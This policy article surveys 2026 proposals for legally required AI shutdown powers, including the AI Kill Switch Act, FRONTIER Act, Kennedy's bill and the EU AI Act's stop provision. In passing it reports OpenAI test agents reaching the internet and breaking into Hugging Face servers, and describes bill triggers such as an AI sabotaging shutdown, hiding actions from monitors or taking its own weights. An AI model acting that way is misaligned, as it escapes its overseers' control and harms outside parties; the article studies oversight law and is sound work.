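No American law written for AI gave an official the power to overrule OpenAI's staff when they decided on June 27, 2026 to leave a suspicious test running. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it did so through export controls. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez, points out that the government never published that order or stated its legal basis. A week before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security, but its section on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

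Several bills would fill this gap, but they differ on who could order a shutdown, what would have to happen first, and whether the order could cover models that a company uses only internally.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress in July 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It would impose duties on companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

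Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Lieu's office also lists throttling as a requirement, but the text directs the Secretary only to consider requiring it, along with other partial measures such as moving customers to an earlier version.

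The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
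4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order, warn users, and preserve the weights and activity records.

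A company that thought the order was a mistake would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would soon ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its system (about $1.4 million a day), but a company that earned $50 billion a year (about $137 million a day) could pay it and keep the system running. The Attorney General could also sue for a court order, which would be harder to ignore than a fine.

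### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The Secretary probably could not have issued an order in either case.

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as taking place in a "controlled environment". Once the agents reached the open internet, OpenAI no longer controlled their environment, so officials could argue that the break-in fell outside the exclusion. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on a structured test when they broke in. The bill does not define "other structured testing" or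 require it to take place in a controlled environment.

A court might accept either argument. OpenAI's fits the wording slightly better, but it would let a company avoid an order by calling a run a test, however much damage the run did to outsiders. Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on a computer the testers have no permission to use.

The other difficulty is that the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, but the text is less clear. A company has duties only if it offers a system to others, yet the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of its computing power. OpenAI sells other models, so officials could argue that its duties extend to an expensive prototype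 too. OpenAI would have good grounds to object, because the definition of a covered company refers throughout to the same technology that the company offers and earns money from.

Even if the bill had applied, the 15-day report would have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due on August 4, more than three weeks after the agents took secrets from the first Hugging Face server. A report on the earlier signs would have been more useful. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents in training had reached the internet, and training is not obviously "structured testing". If this internet access had counted as an incident, officials would have heard about it by mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

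### Acting before anything has happened

Three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, so the Secretary could sometimes act before any harm was done. An agent disguising its commands to get past a monitor might be enough, for instance. But the bill would not allow an order based only on evidence that a model could do serious harm. In June, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not caused deaths, hidden anything from its monitors or pursued a goal of its own. Under the bill, the Secretary would probably have had no power to order its withdrawal.

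Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the bill covers internal use, it would apply to prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

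That trigger may still be too demanding for an incident like July's. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test in June, and an official with the same evidence would have had to conclude that a catastrophe was imminent before ordering a shutdown. The damage also turned out to be limited. Lieu's bill sets a lower threshold for danger but requires more proof that something has already gone wrong. A law could combine the two approaches by allowing brief, narrow orders on early evidence and requiring a catastrophic risk for a complete shutdown.

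The FRONTIER Act would also give officials more ways to learn of a danger. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess how companies detect and respond to risks, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Under Lieu's bill, officials could issue subpoenas and investigate, but their only regular source of information would be the companies' own reports.

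In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence". According to Crowell & Moring, one criterion in their definition is the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

### Open-weight developers

A company that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, because it doesn't run the model for others and usually doesn't earn $500 million from it. The bill covers access through an "other similar mechanism", which might include downloads, but the revenue test would exclude most publishers. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights, so a later rule could cover more of them.

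A cloud company that hosts somebody else's open model could be covered if it earned enough from that model, because coverage under the bill depends on whether a company operates a system and offers it to others, not on whether it developed the system. The Secretary could order the company to stop its own copies, but other people's copies would keep running.

The exemption may also encourage some companies to publish their weights. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could release a model for download and leave the hosting to many smaller firms, none of which earned $500 million from it. Officials would then have nobody they could order to stop the model. Most large developers have a strong reason not to do this, because they make money by selling access.

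### Leaving the switch with the company

A bill from John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require a kill switch from anyone selling an advanced model in the United States. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the developer, not the government, would be responsible for deciding when to use the switch, according to Anews. A developer has the records of what its system is doing and can act without waiting for three government officials to consult one another. Leaving the decision to developers also gives politicians no new way to punish a company they dislike.

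But the developer loses money when it shuts a system down, and it may misread the warning signs, as OpenAI did in June. Kennedy's bill would ensure that the developer could shut a system down, but would not help if the developer chose not to.

On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. The next day, Paul told reporters that imposing rules on a whole industry in one day would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

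Thresholds like those in Lieu's bill address part of this objection, since few makers of medical software would meet them. But if a pharmacy's prescription checker were built on a large company's model, it would stop working if the government shut that model down. The pharmacy would therefore need a plan for working without the software, even though it would have no duty to build a switch.

### California, Europe and Asia

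In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch. The order does not require companies to build anything.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The provider builds it, and the people the customer assigns to oversee the system use it. The customer must also suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. But Perez found that no public authority can order anyone to press the button. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems,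 some to December 2, 2027 and others to August 2, 2028.

The European Commission has a separate power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to Lieu's emergency order than Article 14 is, although it applies to a model's availability on the market rather than the operation of a particular system.

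| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to maintain a switch; Homeland Security can order its use after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Duty to have a switch; the company decides when to use it | Paul blocked fast-track passage on September 16 |
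| California's SB 1047 | Duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Newsom's 2026 order | Experts consider a kill switch | Study ordered in September |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Stop procedure for people overseeing high-risk systems | Enacted; start postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems that are already running. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no specific agency is responsible for preparing for one. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers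 must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can also require a suspension. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### What a duty to stop must settle

A law that requires companies to have a switch answers only one of the four questions that Perez thinks any stop rule must settle:

1. What can be stopped, where, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, and who may object?
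3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence?

His simplest example is the stop button beside an escalator. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. Even so, when a man's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. With an AI system, the danger is harder to see, few people have permission to stop it, and stopping it can cause harm.

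Lieu's bill answers the first two questions fairly well and the third in part, since it lists the incidents that justify an order but doesn't specify how certain the Secretary must be that one occurred. It barely addresses the fourth. If OpenAI's engineers believed that an agent had misunderstood its task and officials believed that it was hiding something, the Secretary's view would prevail until a court reviewed it. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but not an independent technical expert.

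Perez adds that a stop rule should specify what people must preserve and when the system may run again. The bill requires companies to keep the weights, but sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. In June, Anthropic and the government had to negotiate those conditions while the models were offline. A company that knew the conditions beforehand could start working to meet them immediately.

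Perez also examined reports of 1,213 incidents involving AI. Two language models from rival laboratories classified each one independently, and he himself settled their disagreements about autonomous systems and physical harm. In about 80 percent of the incidents, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical control acting in real time. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and service providers, for example by withdrawing a product or suspending a permit.

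Among cases where a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. These totals seem to support passing a law before building better switches, but technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about systems like OpenAI's. The figure of 506 also depends on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. If the real difficulty is detecting deepfakes, many of those cases would count as technical.

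### Mistaken and politically motivated orders

An official who misreads the evidence could force several companies to stop at once, while a false alarm at one company can interrupt its own service. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and would require each order to be proportionate. These limits are useful, and suspending one account over a false alarm would do little damage. But the bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order, and a week is a long time for a hospital or bank to wait for the first answer to an appeal.

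Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about abuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government kill switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and thinks it conflicts with the constitutional protection of free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar concerns. A government with this power could shut down an AI service that millions of people use for information, perhaps shortly before an election.

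Supporters can reply that the government already stops models, and that a statute with listed triggers, a report to Congress and court review would give companies more protection than they have now. In June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and published no legal reasoning. Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although no law required the delay. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

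That reply would be stronger if Lieu's bill replaced the older powers, but it leaves export controls in place, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions could use those controls again. The bill's triggers are also less restrictive than they look. Concealing an action or pursuing an unintended goal counts as an incident even if it does no damage, and a large developer runs so many agents that a hostile official could probably find an example. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it would be harder to abuse, and would also limit the harm from an honest mistake.

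### A minimum that becomes the maximum

Thierer also objects that companies would do what the law required and then stop competing on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline". The bill provides some basis for this concern. A company must carry out an order "as soon as practicable", with no fixed time limit, and the government's detailed standards for shutdowns would be voluntary. A developer whose switch took six hours might comply as fully as one whose switch took 35 seconds.

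But a legal minimum can only hold companies back if they would otherwise exceed it, and most organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop an agent. Most of them are customers, which the bill would not cover, so the survey does not show that the large developers are equally unprepared. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, disagrees with Thierer. He argues that customers will trust a developer that can shut down its agents, and that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". If he is right, companies will have a commercial reason to build better switches than the law requires. Congress could reduce the risk of a false baseline by requiring regular drills and the publication of shutdown times, so that customers could compare companies.

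### Orders that stop at the border

American officials cannot enforce an order against a developer whose staff, servers and customers are all in China. Thierer concludes that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage without restricting foreign systems. He compares AI with commercial drones, blaming China's lead in that industry on years of American approvals and paperwork.

American developers may be at less of a disadvantage than he suggests, because Chinese companies face shutdown powers too. Under rules from 2023, Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended in serious cases or if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Perez finds that these rules exist mainly to control information, so they may not help with an agent that breaks into other companies.

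The US government would also have some influence over foreign systems. Lieu's bill does not limit its duties to American companies, and Kennedy's would apply to any advanced model sold in the United States. A foreign developer that refused an order could lose access to American customers. If it left the American market, its model could still attack American computers from abroad, and only another government could order a shutdown.

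### Supporters, opponents and the new Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, all of which campaign for AI safety rules, support Lieu's bill. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. Support might fall if pollsters asked about drawbacks, such as losing a service that people rely on at work.

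President Trump opposes most new restrictions on the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. On September 14, after several AI executives had called for slower development, he wrote that strong regulation would drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. His administration has also opposed state rules. In February, the White House called a Utah bill on AI safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill later died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything about AI.

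The midterm elections in November changed the prospects of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants the current Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on January 3, or he will have to introduce it again. Moran will help lead a new bipartisan House group on AI safety.

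Democrats disagree about how far a federal law should override state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A state kill-switch law fits none of those categories neatly, so it is unclear whether the act would have blocked one. Trahan now proposes to let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte has not agreed to the change. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum and is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on what a final law should contain.

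If Trump vetoed a shutdown bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
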